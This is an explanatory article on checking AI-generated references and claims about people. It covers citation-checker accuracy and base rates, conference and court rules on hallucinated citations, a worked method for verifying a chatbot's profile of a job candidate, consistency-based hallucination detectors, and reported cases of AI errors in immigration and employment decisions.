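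In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) built a test with 14 kinds of error, mostly by altering real references to machine learning papers. Looking up the DOI catches few of these errors because a real DOI attached to the wrong paper still works. GPT-5.1 flagged many genuine references because it tended to treat a failed lookup in any one database as proof of fabrication. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if it is missing from several databases or if a detail conflicts with the record. Their best result comes from a program that checks the databases by fixed rules and passes only uncertain cases to a language model. They designed that program alongside the test, so they treat the result as an upper limit.

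High scores can also come from easy test material. In *CiteAudit*'s other test, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references, which came from clean official records. When the genuine references came from real manuscripts, it wrongly flagged 1,379 of 2,889. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that its checker caught 94 of 100 known fabrications, but the test included no genuine references, so a program that flagged everything would have caught all 100.

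A language model without database access may also flag genuine papers as fabricated, especially new ones. In Kim and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 did this to 41% of the genuine papers from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025, apparently because it didn't recognize them.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested a tool for repairing citations. It takes an identifier or title and fetches the publisher's record without using a language model. When models revised their references against these records, the share of references that were correct in every detail rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of the details that had been correct became wrong. The tool helped much less when the model had started from the wrong paper, because the tool then fetched the record for that paper.

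Naser's classifier uses 27 features of a reference's text, such as the number of authors and the length of the journal's name, without consulting a database. Naser reports its performance as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen hallucinated reference as more suspicious than a randomly chosen verified one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1.

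The classifier scored 0.876 on references from models it had been trained on. When Naser trained it on references from nine models and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each model, the average fell to 0.834. The scores ranged from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini, so it may do badly on references from a model left out of its training. Its labels are also imperfect. A model with web search checked 75 references from Naser's strictest category of hallucinations and classified eight as real.

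Naser suggests using the classifier to decide which references need a database search, and estimates that this would avoid 40% to 60% of the searches. That seems risky for an important document. Hallucinated references in the sample had fewer authors on average and rarely included "et al.", so the classifier could miss a fabricated reference with a long author list or flag a genuine paper by one author.

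### Why most flagged references can be genuine

When fabricated references are rare, even a good checker produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 references are fabricated, and that a checker flags 95% of fabricated references (its sensitivity) and clears 98% of genuine ones (its specificity). It will flag about 10 fabricated references and about 20 genuine ones.

Fabricated references flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

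Genuine references flagged: 990 × 0.02 = 19.8

Share of flagged references that are fabricated: 9.5 / (9.5 + 19.8) = 0.32

The checker flags about 29 references, and only a third of them are fabricated. The 2% error rate applies to 990 genuine references, so it produces more alarms than the ten fabricated ones can. The result changes a great deal with the share that is fabricated:

| Share fabricated | Flagged per 1,000 | Share of flagged references that are fabricated | Fabricated references missed |
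|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 21 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 1% | 29 | 32% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 113 | 84% | 5 |
| 40% | 392 | 97% | 20 |

A published biomedical paper probably belongs near the top of the table, and a list that a chatbot wrote from memory near the bottom. For the chatbot's list, nearly all the flagged references are fabricated, but the check misses 20 other fabricated ones, so someone still has to look up the references that passed.

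Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few fabrications. In the 1% example, raising the sensitivity to 100% increases the share of alarms that are correct only from 32% to 34%, while raising the specificity to 99% increases it to 49%.

The same arithmetic applies to *CiteAudit*'s system. In its real-world test, 14% of all references were bad, and 75% of the references the system flagged were bad. With the same error rates and only 1% bad references, about 16% of the flagged references would be bad. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, found the same problem on a small scale when he checked 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two search tools for research papers. The checker marked seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven were real works with faulty or missing details.

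### What remains hard

Tools like Consensus and Undermind rarely invent references because ordinary code can restrict what the model cites. In the design Tay describes, the system labels each paper it retrieves, the model cites the labels, and a script rejects any label that doesn't belong to a retrieved paper. The script cannot check whether the model has described the paper correctly, but some newer tools try to. SemanticCite compares a claim with the paper's full text and classifies it as supported, partly supported, unsupported or uncertain. Such tools need access to the text, and the language model that judges support can misread a paper, as can the model that wrote the claim, so a person still has to read the passage when the claim is important.

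A genuine reference can look fabricated when the work is missing from databases. This is likely with theses, local newspapers, government reports and new preprints. For these, a library catalogue or the issuing body's archive is more useful than another search of Crossref.

A fabricated work that is already in an index can pass an automated check even when the software works correctly. *Hallucination Detector* recommends comparing several indexes, since an invented work that matches one is less likely to match them all. But indexes copy from each other, so several listings may have a single origin. The best protection is to obtain the text itself from a publisher, library or court that can be held responsible for it.

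### What arXiv, conferences, journals and courts require

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. FlowingData (2026) reproduces the announcement, which makes each author responsible for a paper's contents "irrespective of how the contents were generated". Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence". This evidence can include citations to non-existent papers or a chatbot's leftover instructions to fill in the real numbers.

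Tay understood the announcement to mean that a banned author's later papers must first be accepted by a peer-reviewed venue, but Sigurðsson says arXiv imposes this condition only in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically lifts it after three such papers. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. For a collaboration of thousands, it would leave the main penalty to the collaboration and might suspend the person who submitted the paper. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) support the ban but doubt that arXiv can enforce it at scale.

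Conferences can reject papers with fabricated citations before publication. ICLR, a leading AI conference, treats hallucinated references as a breach of its code of ethics and rejects the papers without review. According to ICLR (2026), it rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions for 2026 on procedural or content grounds, but that total includes every kind of violation, not just hallucinated references. The language-processing conference ACL rejected papers it had already accepted. Badalova and Mayr report that ACL's final checks found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 of them. ACL requires the affected papers to go through the normal resubmission process, according to its statement on the rejections.

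EMNLP, another language-processing conference, has the strictest rule of these. GPTZero, which supplies the software, announced that it would check every reference in every submission and that senior members of the programme committee would examine the flagged ones. A single unverifiable reference may lead to rejection and make all the authors ineligible for EMNLP in 2026 and 2027. This standard requires much less proof than arXiv's "incontrovertible evidence", and a genuine but obscure report could be judged unverifiable. The committee's review is especially important because GPTZero flagged 47% of the genuine references in *CiteAudit*'s test, though a rival tool's developers ran that test and the software may have improved since.

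Journals mostly act after publication by correcting or retracting the paper. Tay describes a machine learning book that Springer Nature retracted because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references, and an article retracted after reports that 12 of its 14 references did not exist. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, makes authors responsible for checking that they do not cite retracted articles, except to discuss the retraction.

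Courts rely largely on duties that predate chatbots. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. The judge in Mata fined the lawyers under this rule, which does not mention AI. Some judges have added requirements. In 2023, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas ordered lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked the AI's output against print reporters or traditional legal databases.

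In England, the High Court set out the penalties a lawyer can face in Ayinde v Haringey in June 2025. A court can reprimand the lawyer publicly, order them to pay costs, refer them to their regulator or start contempt proceedings. In the most serious cases, such as when a lawyer deliberately puts false material before the court, it can refer them to the police.

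## How to check a statement about a person

A DOI leads to one work, but a name can lead to many people, and most facts about them appear in no index. Checking a statement about a person therefore takes more steps than checking a citation:

1. Split the text into single claims.
2. Drop the claims that are irrelevant to the decision.
3. Establish that each source concerns this person, using at least two identifiers besides the name.
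4. Find the original record.
5. Check its date.
6. Mark inferences as inferences.
7. Ask the person about anything adverse.

In this invented example, Nora Whitlow has applied to be finance director of a charity. A recruiter asks a chatbot with web search to describe her and gets six sentences:

> Nora Whitlow has been a chartered accountant since 2011 and has two children. She is head of finance at Tarnfield Housing. In 2022 she won the Northern Charity Finance Award. In 2019 a disciplinary panel fined her for misstating a client's accounts. She left Ostley Foods in 2017 because of errors in its accounts. She runs marathons.

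### Splitting the text and dropping what is irrelevant

A sentence can be partly true. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check biographies written by early chatbots and found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The sentence about Ostley Foods makes three claims: Whitlow left in 2017, the accounts contained errors, and the errors were her reason for leaving. The first two are true, but no source establishes the third.

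Checkers can also split a statement too finely. A checker who listed only the departure and the errors would confirm both without checking whether one caused the other, so a causal link needs its own line on the list. *CREDENCE* (2026), a paper on splitting claims, cites work by Hu and colleagues in which overly fine splitting sometimes harmed fact-checking.

The profile splits into ten claims, and the recruiter drops two of them, the children and the marathons, before searching. Looking them up could reveal details of Whitlow's family or health that the charity does not need and would find hard to ignore. But personal details help to tell people apart, so the recruiter can keep a birth year or home town in the notes without including it in the profile.

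### Making sure it is the same person

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* describes a biography of Dick Hanley by a version of Meta's Llama 2, in which he is born in 1936 and dies in 1970. Wikipedia supports every claim in it, but the birth date is that of a swimmer and the date of death is that of another Dick Hanley, known for American football. The paper proposes deciding which person the text fits best, then checking every claim against sources about that person only. When human checkers did this for 100 of the model's biographies, the share of supported claims fell from 94.8% to 78.4%.

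Outside Wikipedia, the checker first has to work out which pages are about the same person. The paper suggests following links, for example from a student's LinkedIn profile to a homepage and from there to a list of publications. Without links, the checker has to compare identifiers. Suppose 300 other people share a candidate's name, one in 60 of them has the same birth year, and one in 100 lives in the same town. If birth year and town are independent, there is about a 5% chance that any of the 300 matches the candidate on both.

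Others who match on name and birth year: 300 × 1/60 = 5

Others who match on name, birth year and town: 300 × 1/60 × 1/100 = 0.05

With one identifier, five people with the same name could still match. Adding a second makes a wrong match unlikely if the two are unrelated. "Accountant" and "head of finance" usually go together, so using both rules out few more people than using one.

The disciplinary panel's decision concerns a Nora Whitlow who ran her own practice in Plymouth. The candidate's CV gives a different membership number and shows that she was working for Tarnfield in 2019. The two claims about the fine conflate two people, so the recruiter deletes both.

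Stricter matching requires more personal data, so it makes sense to start with what the candidate has already supplied. If a source gives only one identifier, the recruiter should treat it as unmatched. This will sometimes discard a true and serious finding, but accepting the source risks holding a stranger's record against the candidate.

### Records, dates and inferences

An original record comes from the body that made the decision or ran the event, such as a court, a university or a professional register. News articles and online profiles often copy one another, so five of them may amount to one source. The accountants' register shows that Whitlow qualified in 2011. The award organiser lists a different winner for 2022, so the recruiter deletes the award.

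A name's absence from a list is good evidence against a claim only if the list should be complete. Min and colleagues' checkers rejected a claim that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra* because neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentioned it. Her absence from a full cast list would have been stronger evidence. Original records can be slow or expensive to get, and some bodies release them only with the person's consent, so it may be better to delete a minor claim than to check it.

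Tarnfield's staff page still lists Whitlow as head of finance, but the page has no date. The company's 2025 annual report names her successor, so the recruiter changes "is" to "was" and adds the year. If the newest dated source had been from March 2024, "was head of finance in March 2024" would have been safer than "is".

The only source for Whitlow's reason for leaving Ostley Foods is a June 2017 article about the company's corrected accounts. It mentions that she left that month but gives no reason, so the model has inferred one. It is better for the recruiter to move the inference to a list of questions for Whitlow than to keep it and label it as an inference. Keeping it would preserve something that might matter in a finance job, but a busy reader may remember the suspicion without the label.

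### Asking the person

Whitlow replies that she had accepted Tarnfield's offer in April 2017 and sends the dated letter. The letter does not prove why she left, but it is better evidence than the model's guess.

A recruiter who asks a candidate about an adverse statement should also ask for a document where one is likely to exist, because the candidate has an interest in denying the statement. But the candidate can also quickly clear up things that a stranger could not settle by searching. Showing the source along with the question lets the candidate point out a mistaken identity, and the candidate may have a legal right to correct the record. The recruiter should check identity before asking, so that candidates do not have to answer for offences that are plainly a namesake's.

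If the candidate can settle the remaining question herself, asking her is also usually less intrusive than searching further. Each new search can reveal more about her life and the lives of people who share her name, and may pass her details to a chatbot company. The case for searching further is strongest when the job carries serious risks and there is an official record that she would have reason to hide. Employment law may limit such searches.

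| Sentence | Finding | Step that catches it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant, two children | The register confirms the qualification; the children are irrelevant | 2 | Chartered accountant since 2011 |
| Tarnfield Housing | Outdated post | 5 | Head of finance until 2025 |
| Award | Invention | 4 | Nothing |
| Fine | Conflation | 3 | Nothing |
| Ostley Foods | Inference presented as fact | 6, then 7 | Left in 2017 |
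| Marathons | Irrelevant | 2 | Nothing |

### When no record exists

Some claims cannot be checked. Suppose the profile had added that Whitlow's colleagues found her difficult. No register records such opinions, and a search could at best find another page with the same remark. The same problem arises with an event at a small company that closed and left no archive.

A claim about a person has to be left out if there is no record to check it against. An untraceable reference can be labeled "unverified" until its author supplies a copy, but an accusation with that label is still in the file, and the person has no record to disprove it with.

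A model's claim that no record supports is very weak evidence that anything happened, though leaving it out could still hide a real problem. A recruiter who is worried about how a candidate treats colleagues can ask a referee an open question and get a first-hand account. If the unrecorded claim is favourable, the recruiter can ask the candidate to support it.

### Software that splits and checks claims

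FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates splitting a text into claims and part of the search for evidence. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages and had human checkers compare each claim with Wikipedia. A system's score is the average share of claims that Wikipedia supports, leaving out biographies the system declined to write. ChatGPT scored 58% overall, but its score fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often to 16% for those mentioned least often. Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71%. It attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so a citation was almost no help in judging whether a sentence was right.

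Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built a version in which a language model does the checking. Its best estimates came within two percentage points of the human scores. These scores are averages, in which wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out, so the tool can estimate a model's score accurately and still be wrong about a particular claim.

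FActScore also gives every claim equal weight and assumes that sources do not conflict. Whitlow's profile shows what this can hide:

| Rule for accepting a claim | Claims accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Some web page supports it | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| A page about the right Whitlow supports it | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| The claim is also up to date | 5 of 10 | 50% |

The first rule rejects only the claims about the award and the reason for leaving Ostley Foods, so it accepts the claim about the fine, the most damaging error in the profile.

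Later tools work on more kinds of text. SAFE, from 2024, rewrites vague references such as "she", removes claims it considers irrelevant and searches Google to check the rest. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that critics found this filter also removed many checkable claims. VeriScore extracts only checkable claims and considers the surrounding sentences.

More recent tools try to avoid unnecessary searches. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes one called FaStFact, which first checks how confident a model is about a claim. *EAVer* (2026) presents a system that groups related claims, searches only when its confidence is low, and stores the evidence for reuse. Grouping should help with biographies, but skipping the search seems risky when the claim is about a private person, because the model's confidence may come from what it has learned about someone else with the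 same name.

### Asking the model again

Invented facts often change when a user repeats the question, as Adam Kalai's birthday did. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. Their method collects several answers to the same question and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The simplest version of semantic entropy is then

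SE = −Σ p ln p

where p is a group's share of the answers and the sum covers all groups. For a biography, the method splits the text into claims and has a model write questions that each claim would answer. It collects three new answers to each question and adds the original claim, which makes four. If the question is which award Whitlow won in 2022, the possible results include:

All four agree: −1 × ln 1 = 0

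Three agree: −0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25 = 0.56

All four differ: −4 × 0.25 ln 0.25 = 1.39

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning, and a higher value suggests that the model is guessing. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 150 claims GPT-4 made about 21 people with Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Semantic entropy detected false claims better than two simpler methods, one of which was to ask the model whether the claim was likely to be true. But it can raise false alarms. In another test, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service began.

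The method would probably catch Whitlow's award but miss the fine and the old post, because both come from real pages that each new search is likely to find again.

### Why agreement does not prove truth

Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this limitation by collecting 15 further answers to each question. On science questions, semantic entropy separated one Llama model's varying errors from its correct answers with an AUC of 0.88. For errors that the model repeated every time, the AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more.

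High agreement among a model's answers can be misleading. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

When a model reasons before it answers, its errors may be harder to notice by comparing repeated answers to the same question. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to a question were more likely to match with reasoning on. In one set of maths problems, the chance rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so agreement between answers was still some evidence that they were correct.

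These experiments used science, trivia and maths questions, so their error rates do not apply to biographies. The same problem probably does occur in biographies, since a rumour on many websites can lead a model to give the same wrong answer every time.

Consulting a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models accept the same false claim:

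FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. Suppose that one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.25, roughly what Gorbett and colleagues found for models' written answers, the result is

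0.10 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.300 × 0.218 = 0.021

Two models would both accept about 2.1% of false claims, four times as many as if their errors were independent. In one comparison, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Choosing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors but had little consistent effect on how many false claims both accepted.

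Studies differ on how often models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Tan and colleagues found that a Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which a Qwen model repeated one. The format probably explains much of the gap, since a multiple-choice question offers only a few ways to be wrong. An open question about a person is closer to Tan and colleagues' test, so a second model is more useful for finding invented claims than the 60% figure suggests.

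That advantage disappears when both models read the same page. Two chatbots that find Tarnfield's old staff page will agree that Whitlow still works there, but their agreement is no more evidence than the page itself. A majority vote among many models does not remove the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

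### Removing doubtful claims automatically

Conformal methods use human-checked answers to determine how much of a new answer to delete. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes the original version, which Mohri and Hashimoto published in 2024. For example, a developer with 99 checked biographies might want at least 90% of new ones to contain no false claims.

A model gives every claim in the 99 biographies a confidence score from 0 to 1. For each biography, the developer finds the lowest cut-off that would have removed all its false claims. The developer sorts the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, since (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. If that cut-off is 0.82, the system deletes every claim in a new biography that scores below 0.82.

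The guarantee holds on average, so it does not show which biographies still contain an error. It also holds only if the new claims resemble the checked ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) warns that differently worded questions or a change of model can break this condition. A cut-off based on politicians with Wikipedia pages may therefore be wrong for a job candidate with almost no public record.

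A strict cut-off can also delete most of the text, and an empty answer counts as free of errors. Some systems have a language model repair the remaining text, but Emmenegger and colleagues point out that this can introduce new fabrications. Their alternative scores whole answers and keeps only those that pass, or abstains if none do. In tests on biographies and maths problems, it gave more useful answers than deleting claims did, with the same statistical guarantee.

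Like any omission, a deletion can also mislead, for example if the filter removes an acquittal but keeps the charge.

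## Errors in hiring and performance reviews

A recruiter has time to check ten claims about one finalist, as the charity's recruiter did with Nora Whitlow. But employers also use language models to sort hundreds of applications before that stage and to write about employees after hiring, often in text that the person described never sees.

In 2025, Resume Builder, a CV-writing service, surveyed 1,342 American managers. About six in ten said they used AI in decisions about the people who report to them, such as raises, promotions and dismissals. About one in five of these said they frequently let it decide without human input. These figures are only a rough guide, because the managers reported their own behaviour and "using AI in a decision" could mean anything from editing a sentence to choosing whom to dismiss.

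### Where models enter

| Task | Likely error | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a candidate | A namesake's record, or an old job given as current | The candidate, if the employer shows the result |
| Summarising a CV | A missing qualification, a wrong date or a detail the CV never gave | Anyone who compares the summary with the CV |
| Scoring CVs | A low score that rests on a misread or inferred fact | Hardly anyone, unless the software records its reasons |
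| Transcribing an interview | Words nobody spoke, or an answer given to the wrong speaker | The people in the room, or anyone with the recording |
| Drafting a review from notes | An invented event, or a guess about who was at fault | The employee, or a manager who rereads the notes |

Scores are harder to check than summaries or transcripts. An employer can compare a summary with the CV and see that it leaves out a nursing licence, but a score of two out of five contains no statement to compare. Transcripts become hard to check once the employer deletes the recording. In a panel interview, for example, software could attribute an interviewer's question about a dismissal to the candidate, and months later nobody may remember who said it.

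Employers also get little feedback about errors in screening. Suppose a company has a model summarise 400 CVs in ten statements each, and each statement has a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, about 9.6% of the summaries will contain at least one error. If the company interviews 20 people and rejects the other 380, about two of the interviewed candidates and 36 of the rejected ones will have a faulty summary. The interviews may expose the errors in the two summaries, but nobody is likely to discover those in the other 36. The company could therefore overestimate the summaries' accuracy, particularly if errors tend to lower a candidate's chances. Checking a random sample of rejected CVs against their summaries would give it a fairer estimate.

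### Invention, vagueness and bias

Suppose a manager gives a chatbot these notes about an employee called Dana: "Launch three weeks late. Covered for Tom in May. Clients like her." It returns this draft:

> Dana missed the launch deadline by three weeks but responded well to feedback. Clients value her work. She should communicate more strategically.

The notes mention no feedback, so the model has invented it. They also don't give the reason for the delay. A supplier may have been at fault, so the draft presents an inference as fact when it blames Dana. The draft also leaves out her work for Tom, which might have counted towards a raise. The manager can find all three problems by comparing the draft with the notes.

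The advice to communicate more strategically is too vague to be true or false, so Dana couldn't disprove it or act on it. The manager should either replace it with an example or delete it.

Bias usually doesn't show in a single review, so finding it requires comparing what a model writes or decides about different people with similar records. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) did this for CVs by varying the names, and found that the models favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of comparisons. Screening software can therefore read every fact correctly and still discriminate. The best-known American lawsuit about AI in hiring, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns discrimination. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday, which makes personnel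 software, has to answer claims that its tools unlawfully screened out applicants.

There appears to be no published error rate for performance reviews that models draft from managers' notes, or for invented facts in summaries of ordinary CVs. The closest evidence is probably Wang and Song's test with celebrities' names, which shows that models can add facts they were not given. The test does not establish how often an employer should expect this to happen.

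### The Canadian refusal

The clearest reported case of a false work history deciding an application comes from immigration, where officers check applicants' jobs against a set of requirements, much as recruiters do. Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing from Sorbonne University, was a postdoctoral researcher and guest teacher at McMaster University in Ontario when she applied for permanent residence in Canada.

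In late February 2026, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada refused Adé's application. It told her that her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she was claiming. The duties it listed were wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, and programming and troubleshooting. According to *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), Adé had never done any of this work or described it in her application.

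The Toronto Star broke the story on March 24. "I was disoriented how this could happen," Adé told the newspaper, as quoted in Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026). In a disclaimer at the bottom of the refusal letter, the department disclosed that it had used generative AI to help process her application. It added that an officer had verified all the generated content and that it had not used generative AI to make or recommend a decision, according to a Star passage quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. The Star believed this was the department's first explicit mention of generative AI in a refusal.

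Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, said that the software had "hallucinated my client's job description" and that he could not understand how any human being could have made the decision. The department replied that a human officer had made it and that generative AI had played no role. Vukelic asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file.

The department did not explain in its reply where the duties came from. If an officer applies the rules to a summary written by a model, an error in the summary can determine the decision, even though the officer makes it. The department's policy could allow this. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note from about two weeks before the refusal, bars staff from using generative AI tools "in support of decision-making on client applications". But it also lists creating summaries among the department's uses of generative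 AI, and mentions a new internal chatbot that helps staff write, edit and summarise. Jagannathan reports in *Canada says a human always decides your visa* that the department has since repeated that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application.

The case is strong evidence that a false work history led to a refusal and that the promised human check failed, but weaker evidence that a model invented the duties. Moving2Canada (2026), an immigration advice site, reports that the department assessed Adé under a different occupation code from the one in her application, so a model or an officer might have described the duties of the wrong job. The text could also have come from another applicant's file, which would make the error a conflation. The tool's input and output would probably show where the duties came from, and Vukelic said he would love to see what the officer saw.

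Canadian courts have generally accepted the use of software in immigration processing. *AI and accountability* (Karas, 2026) describes two Federal Court cases about Chinook, a program that displays applicants' information to officers. In *Haghshenas* (2023), the court held that a decision was not unfair merely because the department had used Chinook. In *Mehrara* (2024), which involved a later version of the program, the court set aside a refusal because the officer had not engaged with the applicants' detailed evidence. Someone in Adé's position would therefore have a better chance by challenging the false duties than by objecting to the software.

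Adé could do this because the letter listed the duties. A rejected job applicant often gets a one-sentence rejection that gives no reasons, and could not know that the employer had read about an electrician.

### An employer that blamed ChatGPT

In a Texas labour case, an employer argued that ChatGPT had misstated the company's reason for dismissing a worker, but the judge did not believe the employer. Daniela Melendez started work on September 27, 2024, at Autofit, a seller of car-body parts, in Houston. During her first days, a colleague who had worked there for nine years asked what she earned. Melendez said $22 an hour, and the colleague unsuccessfully asked management for the same rate.

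Autofit dismissed Melendez on October 19. Esperanza Guevara, the administrative assistant who told her of the dismissal, said that her performance had been good and that someone else had filled her position. When Melendez applied for unemployment benefits, the Texas Workforce Commission asked Autofit why it had dismissed her. In a written reply, Guevara accused Melendez of "serious breaches of confidentiality" and added that "she shared pay details with colleagues".

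American labour law protects employees who discuss their pay with each other, so the answer looked like an admission. In a sworn statement in July 2025, Guevara said "pay details" referred to Melendez taking other people's sales commissions. At the hearing in March 2026, she said instead that she had typed her reasons into the free version of ChatGPT to make them sound professional, then pasted the result into the form. She did not recall reading it thoroughly, and she had kept no record of the exchange.

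In *Autofit Inc*, Judge Steckler (2026) did not accept that ChatGPT had added the mention of pay without Guevara's help, and noted that Guevara could have removed it in any case. Steckler treated the answer as Autofit's own and found that the company's other reasons for the dismissal were pretexts. According to Above the Law's *Judge Rejects ‘ChatGPT Wrote My Confession’ Defense*, the judge ordered Autofit to reinstate Melendez with back pay and remove the dismissal from her file. The National Labor Relations Board's *Administrative Law Judge Decisions* lists the decision, dated August 10, 2026, as still awaiting review. It will not bind other cases unless the Board adopts it.

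The case is good evidence that an employer can be held to text it pasted without reading, but not that ChatGPT invented anything. Steckler asked why ChatGPT would have chosen pay as the sensitive information rather than, for example, trade secrets. That argument is open to doubt, because pay is a likely example for a model to produce when it expands a phrase like "sensitive information" in a text about an employee. Guevara's changing explanations are a better reason to disbelieve her. A saved copy of the prompt would have shown what she typed, so employers have good reason to keep the notes and the prompt with any statement that a model helps to write.

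### What people get wrong without AI

The same decision contains several unsupported statements that came from people. Melendez's acting manager reported that "coworkers" had told her not to process a disputed sale, but the evidence pointed to only one. He also claimed that she had called the sale a "win-win", but the colleague who supposedly heard her never confirmed it. He said she did not get along with her colleagues but named none of them, and Guevara repeated the claim to the state agency. Steckler concluded that the acting manager had learned of a second alleged incident only after July 2025, so it could not have been a reason for dismissing her the previous October.

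Human ratings are also unreliable when there is no dispute. Scullen, Mount and Goff, in *Understanding the Latent Structure of Job Performance Ratings* (2000), analysed ratings of 4,492 managers by their bosses, peers and subordinates. Differences peculiar to the individual rater accounted for 62% of the variation in one of the two sets of ratings and 53% in the other. The news coverage of Adé's refusal also contains an error about her, since the Peoples Gazette headline calls her Nigerian while the article says she is from France.

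A model may improve on a manager's memory. A manager writing a review in December may remember November best, but a model given the year's notes, project records and client messages can include what happened in March. This works best if each statement in the draft links to a dated record. Fuller records also carry risks, because they mention more people whose work the model could attribute to the employee, and models tend to make more mistakes with long documents.

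A fair comparison would require managers and models to write reviews from the same records, with independent readers counting the unsupported statements in each. Until somebody does that, neither can be called more accurate. But a company can at least ask a manager how she knows something, whereas a model's explanation of its claim may be another guess. A badly worded instruction in a company's review software could also affect every employee, while one manager's poor memory affects one team.

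### When a screening report counts as a consumer report

The American law that deals most directly with false information about job applicants is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970. It covers consumer reports, which include information about a person's character, reputation or way of life that a company supplies to an employer for a hiring decision. The usual example is a criminal background check. The main steps are:

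1. The employer tells the applicant in writing that it may order a report, and gets permission.
2. The reporting company follows reasonable procedures to make the report as accurate as possible.
3. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer gives them a copy and a summary of their rights.
4. The employer waits a reasonable time. If it then rejects the applicant, it sends a second notice, as Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains.
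5. If the applicant disputes the report, the reporting company investigates, generally within 30 days.

An applicant whose report contained a namesake's conviction could see it at the third step, before losing the job. But these duties apply only when a reporting company supplies the information. A recruiter who looks up an applicant personally is mostly outside the Act, and the same is probably true of one who asks a general chatbot, although a chatbot may be more likely than a background-check company to return a false statement.

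Erin Kistler and another job applicant sued Eightfold AI on January 20, 2026, in a case that tests whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers AI screening. Large employers use Eightfold's software to assess candidates. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) says the software allegedly produces a dossier that rates an applicant's likelihood of success from 0 to 5. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) says it also allegedly labelled people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human had read their applications.

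The plaintiffs in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* argue in their complaint that the Act has no exemption for AI and that applicants cannot review or dispute the reports. The plaintiffs do not have to prove that a report was biased. Eightfold denies the allegations. According to another article in the National Law Review, it says its platform uses data that candidates chose to share or that its customers provided.

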